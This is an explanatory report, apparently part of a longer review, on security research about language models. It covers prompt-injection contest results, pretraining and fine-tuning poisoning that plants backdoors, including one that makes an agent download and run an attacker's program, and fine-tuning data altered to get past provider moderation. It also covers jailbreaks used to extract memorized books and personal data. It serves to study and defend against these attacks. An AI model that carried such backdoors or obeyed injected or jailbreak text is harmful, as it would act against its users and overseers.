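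An attack's success generally depended less on its strategy than on the model it targeted. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, such as faking an error message or impersonating an administrator. For 24 of the strategies, the success rate was between 3.0% and 4.3%, while rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The most successful strategy, which inserts text that imitates the model's own reasoning, was among the top three for Claude models, GPT models and open models. Open models were also vulnerable to some strategies that did not rank highly overall. A team that tunes its defense to the attacks it sees most often on open models could therefore protect against the wrong ones.

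### Attacks that failed on their own source model

Many attacks that had passed the contest's checks on a model failed when Gray Swan ran them again on the same model. The repeat rate was 50% or more on the Claude and GPT models, about the same as on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL.

Contests collect attacks that worked at least once, and because an agent's behavior varies from run to run, these include some that usually fail. If an attack has a 10% chance of working and a participant tries it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the attack will probably enter the collection. When the organizers run it once more, it has a 90% chance of failing.

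Transfer rates are easier to interpret alongside the repeat rate, which is how often an attack works again on its source model. If the repeat rate is 50%, a 25% success rate on another model means that half of the attack's effect carried over. Without the repeat rate, a reader might conclude that three-quarters of the effect was lost. For the same reason, the 44% to 81% success rates of the attacks from Opus 4.5 understate how much of their effect carried over.

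Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model because there were so many, so they could not distinguish attacks that work reliably from ones that succeeded by chance. Only 44 attacks came from Opus 4.5, so a 44% rate for them has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The near-zero rates for attacks from Qwen3 VL rest on a larger sample and are much more certain.

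### Reusing the contest's attacks

Gray Swan published 95 of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL. Dziemian explains that these were safe to release because they were chosen from attacks that had failed on every closed model. The 95 make up about a third of the attacks sampled from Qwen3 VL, so at least that share failed on every closed model.

This selection makes the public set unsuitable for measuring transfer. If a team ran it on the same closed models and found almost no successes, the result would only reflect how Gray Swan chose the attacks. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a language model for cybersecurity, uses the set to compare that model with a small open Qwen model, and warns that the attacks are not representative of those a deployed agent would face. Outside researchers cannot download the full benchmark, but they can ask Gray Swan to run it on a model.

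Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on the open ones, so that it could train its models to resist them. Such training could make future replays misleading, since a closed model might resist an attack from Qwen3 VL only because its developer had trained on that attack. Developers of open models can also use this kind of material. Reflection used prompt injection scenarios from Gray Swan to train its open model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

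### Differences from deployed agents

The second contest compared closed models rather than complete closed systems. When a company's API included filters, Gray Swan asked the company to turn them off. This makes the comparison with open models fairer, but the results may overstate how often the same attacks would work on a customer's product.

Most models also ran without extended reasoning, to avoid disadvantaging those that lacked the feature. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning seems to have helped Kimi K2, against which 30% of the re-run attacks succeeded with reasoning and 35% without. In the first contest, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (1.47%) than without (1.61%), but slightly more often against o3-mini at its high reasoning setting (4.75%) than at its default (4.23%). Turning reasoning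 on would therefore probably not have changed the broad ranking, though no one tested this on GPT-5 or Opus 4.5.

The agents worked in simulated settings. In many scenarios an AI model or a prepared script supplied the results of the agent's actions, and participants had only one turn to succeed. A real attacker would rarely see the user's conversation or know which tools the agent had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, and 4.8% of the time against agents that used simulated tools such as email and shopping. They suggest that the coding scenarios' greater realism may partly explain the difference.

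A live test produced an even lower success rate. Willison (2026) describes an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 that people tried to trick by email into leaking a secret. None of about 6,000 attempts succeeded, whereas the 0.5% rate that contest participants achieved on Opus 4.5 would have produced about 30 successes. But the assistant used a newer model and had explicit instructions not to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. Attackers also had only one goal, and even in the contest, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios, although participants made an average of only about 320 attempts on each.

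## Poisoned training data and backdoors

Unlike the attacks covered so far, poisoning targets a model's training data, which an attacker can reach in two main ways. One is to publish poisoned pages that a developer's crawler may collect for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the public web. The other is to get poisoned examples into a fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads examples and the company trains a private version of its closed model on them. The customer may be the attacker, or may have gathered bad data unknowingly.

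Outside researchers can test poisoning through fine-tuning on a closed model if the fine-tuning service accepts them as customers. They don't have similar access to pretraining, so they study pretraining poisoning on models they train themselves.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption, attacking them would require more poisoned documents and be harder. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of model size.

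The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, which gave eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

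The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. It does little harm, but researchers can measure its effect during pretraining, before a model has learned to answer questions or refuse requests. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

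With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, yet the same number of poisoned documents was enough for both, and the backdoor became effective at a similar point in training.

The team then planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers also published its intermediate versions. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When the team continued training on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the team had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training, but they tested only three cases, too few to find a rule.

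### From 260 billion tokens to 15 trillion

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The table below extends the calculation to a hypothetical training run of 15 trillion tokens. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would need if they had to make up the same share of the training data that worked on the smallest model.

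| Training run | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |
| Hypothetical | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 312,500 |

The results for the four real models clearly suggest that an attack requires a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a constant share of the training data, since 250 documents worked where a constant share would have required 5,400. If that number stayed constant up to 15 trillion training tokens, an attacker would need to poison only about one token in 36 million.

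That last step is a long extrapolation. The hypothetical run is 58 times as large as the largest in the study, and the study's own runs span a factor of only about 43, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may help the attacker, while additional clean text may dilute the poison. The required number of poisoned examples would stay constant if these effects roughly cancel out, but they need not do so at every scale. Souly's team varied the amount of text at a fixed model size only for its two smallest models, and only by a factor of four.

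The ratio of training tokens to parameters could also matter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 15 trillion tokens would suit a model with 750 billion parameters. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on that much text would mean using 150 tokens per parameter, compared with a maximum of 40 in the study.

### More complex backdoors

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes it more plausible that someone could poison a developer's data, but does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

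In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues directly tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and, in the other, a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker.

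When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the prompts with the file-path trigger. On a single try, the rate was 50.9%. With the rare string as the trigger, the rate in 32 tries was only 10.5%. Control models trained without poison never issued the command when given the same prompts.

But 0.1% of this training text is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller numbers of documents, increasing the amount of clean text in proportion to model size. These are the results for the rare string, again counting at least one success in 32 tries.

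| Model | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, Hu's 250 documents produced no successful agent hijacks at any of the three sizes. This result is not quite comparable with Souly's finding that 250 documents are enough to produce gibberish, because Hu's documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each. Measured in tokens, the closest match to Souly's 250 documents is Hu's 2,500, which had at most a marginal effect.

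The table doesn't support a constant number of poisoned documents for this backdoor either. The same 50,000 documents produced success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, with no steady trend. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results vary widely by chance. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model gave rates from 3.8% to 20%.

Model size had a clearer effect when the team held both the clean text and the poison fixed. The file-path backdoor then succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test this. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters, and they describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger, so their expectation is also an extrapolation.

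A constant number is also the wrong model for an attacker who wants to make a system worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed an approximate power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

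Both C and a changed with model size and training time. Because the damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, a few hundred poisoned documents would do negligible damage in a run of trillions of tokens. A backdoor can work with so few because it has to change the model's behavior only when the trigger appears.

### Why outsiders cannot test a closed model's pretraining

To repeat Souly's experiment on a commercial model, a researcher would need two versions of it, one trained with the poisoned documents and one without. Only the developer can produce them. An outsider could publish poisoned pages and wait for the next model, but would not know whether the developer had collected the pages, whether they had survived filtering, or which model had trained on them. If the trigger then did nothing, the pages might never have reached the model, later safety training might have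 removed the backdoor, or a filter on the finished product might be blocking its output.

A positive result would be easier to interpret, since a model is unlikely to respond to a secret string in a prearranged way by chance. The tester would still have to rule out that the assistant had found the page through a web search. The experiment would also put a backdoor into a product that other people use.

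Closed developers can run poisoning experiments on their own models, and Anthropic has published related work. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model from the Claude family to have two backdoors and found that these survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. This evidence comes from a closed developer's own model, but the team installed the backdoors directly rather than by poisoning the pretraining data. Several Anthropic staff also co-wrote the Souly and Hu papers, but the pretraining experiments in both papers used research models.

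### What filtering and later training might change

Souly's team put its poisoned documents directly into the training data. A poisoned page on the web would first have to get through a developer's collection and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely text posted in public comment sections is to get through. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the posts on saved copies of web pages. They used the filters from Dolma 3, an openly documented training set.

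Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Where they inserted text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates gives an attempt to insert text on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. However, their comments averaged 37.5 words, far less than the 1,680 tokens in one of Souly's documents, so 250 comments may not have the effect of 250 documents. They also found that text in automated advertisements almost never reaches the training data, because crawlers do not capture it.

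These odds hold for one open pipeline. A closed developer's filters may be stricter or looser, and some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish-type poison, the kind Souly's team used, but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims, so the best-measured attack may be one of the easier ones to remove. Hu's most effective documents looked like ordinary technical writing, which gives a filter less to detect.

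After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The evidence on whether this removes a backdoor is mixed.

| Study | Planted behavior | After further clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | Almost gone in Pythia |
| Graf and colleagues | Preferring one company to its rival, with no trigger | About 40% of the effect left in the smallest model, under 15% in the larger ones |
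| Hu and colleagues | Running a malicious command | Almost unchanged in the 4-billion-parameter agent with the file-path trigger |

Souly's test favored the defender because the later training, which taught the model to answer German questions in English, directly opposed the planted behavior. A developer who did not know what the backdoor did might not include such examples. Hu's clean training taught the agent to use a command line but did not contradict the poisoned association, which may be why the association survived.

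Graf and Hu also disagree about the effect of model size. Later training erased more of the effect in Graf's larger models, while Hu's larger models kept a stronger backdoor. Both could be right, because the planted behaviors were so different, and neither study tested models above 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues add that many developers now include a middle stage of training on high-quality text, whose effect on a backdoor nobody has established.

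### The constant-number rule on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Souly and colleagues tested one closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This tests pattern transfer, but at a different stage of training from their main experiment. They trained the model to have the German-switching backdoor, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With each set size, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the set contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

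The team fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Under this formula, increasing the training set a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about five. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit as well, and they ran most tests on the largest set only once because of the cost.

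The team also tested a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. In both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open Llama-3.1-8B, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The closed model needed more poisoned examples than the open one, so the count found on one did not apply to the other. The team could not determine why it needed more, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains a model. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, could be part of the reason. In the German test, varying it moved the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

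Later work on open models shows how much the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor can vary. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent secretly use one of its tools. No backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the training set, and backdoors commonly succeeded from about 1,000. The proportion of poisoned examples again had no consistent effect.

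*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to poisoned training data can make a backdoor more effective. The backdoor was meant to make the open model Qwen3-8B answer in German when the user had a particular name. Poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, and twenty times as many produced at most 4%. With clean examples mixed in, the rate reached 58.7%. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of data by itself could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

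### Larger models and OpenAI's moderation

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models more readily learn bad behavior from poisoned fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on three kinds of poisoned data. One taught compliance with harmful requests, another taught political bias, and the third taught a backdoor that made a model write insecure code in a particular year. An AI judge scored the behavior from 0 to 1, and the team subtracted the score each model had received before fine-tuning.

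Larger models generally learned more from the poisoned data. For harmful requests, the fitted trend implies that a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher, if the regression used natural logarithms. The trend for political bias was weaker but still statistically significant. The trend for the backdoor was also positive, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after the final round of training). It became significant when the team left out Gemma 2, the one family in which larger models seemed to learn less. This is weak evidence for a general rule because the team removed the main exception after seeing the results.

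Bowen's team also fine-tuned four closed models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These tests cannot confirm the trend because OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, but they do show that moderation can add protection. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, OpenAI tested each fine-tuned model as an extra safeguard before releasing it to the customer, and disabled the versions trained on harmful requests.

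OpenAI blocked a politically biased version of GPT-4o mini but not of GPT-4o, which ended up with a bias score near the maximum. Most of the GPT models did not learn the coding backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the highest dose of poisoned data. The team also got a harmful version of GPT-4o past OpenAI's moderation by modifying its training data. It refused 4% of the harmful test requests, down from 94% before fine-tuning.

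### Safeguards removed from models of three companies

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, extended this work to newer models and to other companies' services.

| Fine-tuning service | Closed models tested | Moderation of training data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 | Yes |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | No |
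| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Yes |

The strongest form of the attack removed the safeguards almost completely on all three services, despite the moderation on two of them. Murphy and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests, and had GPT-4o mini score each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness, detail and persuasiveness. The fine-tuned models generally scored 0.8 or more. Without fine-tuning, several well-known jailbreak prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

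The judge did not check whether the answers were correct, so these scores measure willingness better than danger. As a partial check, the team gave four of the OpenAI models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Three did about as well after the attack as before, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. The attack therefore left most of the models' general knowledge intact, so they could probably also answer harmful questions competently.

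Murphy and colleagues argue that earlier studies of open models, and of older closed ones, "tell us little" about current commercial models because companies now guard their fine-tuning services. Their argument has merit for the service as a whole. A researcher who had seen poisoned data corrupt a Llama model would have expected the same data to produce a harmful GPT-4o, but OpenAI disabled the fine-tuned model.

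But OpenAI disabled the model because it had become harmful, as the research on open models would have predicted. Once Murphy's team got past the moderation, the closed models were as easy to corrupt as open ones. The objection also does not apply to Vertex AI, which did not moderate the data at all. Open-model studies correctly identified the weakness in the models, but they could not show how well a company would screen its customers' data.

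Moderation limited the attack somewhat. On Vertex AI, the team could compare the kind of data that passed moderation elsewhere with entirely harmful data. The entirely harmful data raised the harmfulness score of Gemini 1.5 Flash by about 50 percentage points more, and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 10 to 20 points more. Screening that forces an attacker to use weaker data can therefore protect one model much better than another.

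On several closed models, a backdoored version gave more harmful answers than a version trained on harmful data without a trigger. Results on the open models Llama and Qwen were inconsistent, so open models were less useful for predicting this difference. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how capable a model is, but have not tested this.

### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

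Researchers are losing the ability to repeat these tests on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026. Since July 2, an organization can start a training job only if it has used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start one. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

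OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and their fine-tuned versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026, which makes Souly's only closed-model test impossible to replicate. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer wrote that only the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini were still available for fine-tuning. If that is correct, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini remain after the October shutdowns, which also covered GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Outsiders cannot use the fine-tuning service to corrupt OpenAI's current flagship models or to test whether they are as easy to corrupt.

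Tessl, a software company, reported after OpenAI's announcement that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The checks that Murphy's team encountered on these services date from 2025, and either company may have changed them since. Researchers running a new test would first have to establish what the service now screens. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a failed attack meant that the model had become more resistant or only that the moderation had improved.

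## Extraction of memorized training data

A model has memorized a training text if its weights encode that particular text and not just general patterns of language. Researchers extract the text by getting the model to reproduce it word for word, or nearly so. The extracted text may be a person's phone number or a chapter of a novel, so extraction matters for both privacy and copyright. A model can memorize a text and almost never reproduce it, which makes memorization hard to rule out from its outputs alone.

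### How researchers recognize memorized text

The usual test gives a model 50 tokens from a known document and checks whether it reproduces the next 50, about 37 words, exactly. A shorter test would be less reliable because a good model can often predict a short phrase it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with the open model OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. Given passages from Wikipedia entries in that data, the model produced the next 10 tokens correctly 7.5% of the time. For entries written after its training, the rate was about 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

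This test requires a document that researchers believe was in the training data. Without one, they can prompt the model with arbitrary text and search a large collection of web pages for its output.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, used this second approach on open models and ChatGPT. They prompted each model with short random snippets and measured how much of its output consisted of 50-token passages that exactly matched known text. For the models below, that text was nine terabytes of public training data.

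| Model | Access to weights | Share of output that matched |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | Open | 0.031% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 0.515% |
| LLaMA 65B | Open | 0.789% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Closed | 0.852% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), standard method | Closed | 0.02% |
| ChatGPT, new method | Closed | About 3% |

With the standard method, ChatGPT looked safer than any open model in the study and about 40 times safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a similar OpenAI model without the conversational training. The researchers then disrupted ChatGPT's chat behavior, which made it output training data 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorized personal information.

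The usual measurement badly underestimated how much ChatGPT had memorized. In a follow-up test, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and asked the model to complete them. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%. ChatGPT had certainly memorized all 1,000 passages, because it had already produced them under the new method. Chat training had changed how the model responded to a fragment of text without removing the text it had memorized.

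The finding that large models memorize some of their training data therefore held for the closed model, but the attacks did not transfer in either direction. The method that worked on open models recovered almost nothing from ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT method worked on no other commercial model the team tried. The ChatGPT method also disrupted the open LLaMA 7B, but did not make it release training data. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reported two attacks that undo chat training and recover thousands of training examples from proprietary models.

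### Exact probabilities from open weights

With open weights, researchers can calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage without waiting for it to do so. They feed in the real passage and read off the probability the model gives to each correct token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole passage:

probability of a 50-token passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, its chance of producing the whole sequence is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, an average of one success in 200 tries. Running the model once over the text gives all 50 probabilities.

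Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely 14 open models were to reproduce passages from 200 books, moving through each book ten characters at a time. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability that a model would generate it was at least 0.1%. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta and others had used for training.

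Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were extreme exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of *1984*. Passages that it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the book. As a control, the team tested books published after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in these books came near the 0.1% threshold.

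This is impossible through most commercial interfaces, as is the loss calculation in GCG, because they usually return only the model's own text. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on measuring extraction risk through such interfaces, OpenAI and Google provide probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step on some models, but OpenAI provides none on GPT-5. Chat models also tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. To reproduce *Harry Potter*, the team also searched over possible continuations, using a search method that commercial interfaces do not offer.

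The alternative is to prompt the model repeatedly and count how often the passage appears. A passage with a 0.1% probability needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. *The Great Gatsby* contains about 27,000 of the team's overlapping passages, so testing them all this way would take about 81 million queries.

### Recovering books from commercial systems

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried a more direct approach (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave four commercial systems a short piece of a book's opening and asked for the rest in installments. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the team used a jailbreak, which for *Harry Potter* took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. The results below for that book count only nearly exact passages of at least 100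 words in the right order.

| System | Jailbreak needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost after any jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The attack worked unusually well on *Harry Potter*. The team tried 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, but most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book. The attack extracted nearly complete books only from Claude: four, including two still in copyright. It recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, which the models could not have memorized.

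The table doesn't rank the systems by how much they memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1's 4% is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. When the team restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, so the first procedure had not extracted everything the model memorized.

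In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) compared closed models with DeepSeek-V3, an open model that also had chat training. Their method gives the tested model a summary of a scene. A second AI model compares each attempt to reproduce the text with the original and suggests corrections without quoting it. If the tested model refuses, the method adds a jailbreak. The scores below are for 15 public-domain books and measure how closely the output follows the original wording, from 0 to 1.

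| Model | Access to weights | Simple continuation test | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Closed | 0.051 | 0.819 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 0.164 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 0.275 | 0.652 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.042 | 0.255 |

The simple test barely predicted what RECAP would find. Claude scored close to zero on the simple test but highest under RECAP. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3 also did poorly on the simple test, which suggests that chat training, rather than secrecy about the weights, hides much of the memorized text. On copyrighted books, the average score rose from 0.088 to 0.460. RECAP recovered about 3,000 short passages of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude, compared with 75 for the best earlier method.

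On books too recent for the training data, Duarte and colleagues found at most one matching passage per book and model. This is evidence against the possibility that models assemble the right words from RECAP's hints, which come from the book itself. Gemini's low score is harder to interpret, given how much of *Harry Potter* Ahmed's team got from it. The two studies used different books and measures, and Google also has a filter against reciting copyrighted text, which Ahmed's team had to work around.

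### A disputed result from fine-tuning

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make the largest claims, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of 81 other books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, and that all three had memorized the same books to similar degrees (a correlation of at least 0.90).

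Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the 85–90% figure is invalid. Cooper, who also worked on the 2023 ChatGPT study and on Ahmed's, points out that the figure counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. The summaries can also supply the names and phrases that make up a match. Liu's team did not test books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches to expect without memorization. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of real books, the model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

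The criticism of the headline number is convincing, but some of the extraction is real. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine. The longest exceeded 460 words, whereas GPT-4o without fine-tuning produced none longer than 26 words. In the revised paper's best case, passages of at least 50 words extracted from GPT-4o cover 69% of *Coraline*. When the team fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, such passages covered roughly 3% of the average book. The correlation between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a summary that reveals much of the original wording would raise all three models' scores.

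Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in versions from before and after chat training. The earlier version scored up to 92% on their measure and wrote as many as 2,680 consecutive words of a book. The chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on one novelist's work raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The flaws in the measure affect all three versions, so they don't easily explain why the scores fell and then rose again. However, Cooper suggests that fine-tuning on literary prose could itself make a model better at guessing a book's wording.

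### Hidden and absent weaknesses

An attempt to extract a book from a closed system can fail because the model never memorized the book, because chat training taught it not to recite the text, or because a filter removed the text from the output. With an open model, researchers can distinguish these cases by calculating the probability the model assigns to the book's text or by testing a version from before chat training. On a closed system, all three can look the same, so a failed extraction does not rule out memorization.

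When Gemini's filter blocks an answer, the interface can return an empty reply with a notice that names the book. Liu's team received such notices for *The Hunger Games* and *A Game of Thrones*, among others. These notices are evidence of memorization because they suggest that the model had begun to reproduce the text.

A failed extraction attempt isn't evidence of hidden memorization either. Open models have memorized little of most books, so when an attempt fails on a book picked at random, the most likely explanation is that the model memorized little of it. To show that a closed model has memorized text that an attempt failed to extract, researchers need a positive result from another method, as Nasr's team had for ChatGPT.

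### Whether text that nobody can reach matters

One reply is that users have little reason to care about memorized text that they can't extract from the product. Even with an open model, much of it is impractical to extract. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer novel by the same author and estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the older book. Only 12.3% was in passages that would almost certainly appear within 100,000 tries. At a thousand tries a second, extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Users also have little reason to extract the text that is within reach, since copying a novel from Claude costs $120, far more than buying the book.

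The reply holds for a novel, as long as no one can extract the text. But the standard test had also suggested that ChatGPT's memorized text couldn't be extracted, until someone found another method that worked. A company that relies on such a test could be wrong about what its customers will be able to extract next year. Extracting personal information is more serious than extracting fiction, because a single success can expose someone's address, and the person can't undo it.

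How copyright law treats memorized text depends partly on the country. The US Copyright Office has said that one fair-use factor weighs less heavily against a developer with effective safeguards against reproducing protected text. A German court found that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, as Ahmed and colleagues note, but OpenAI has appealed the ruling.

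## Filters and other defenses

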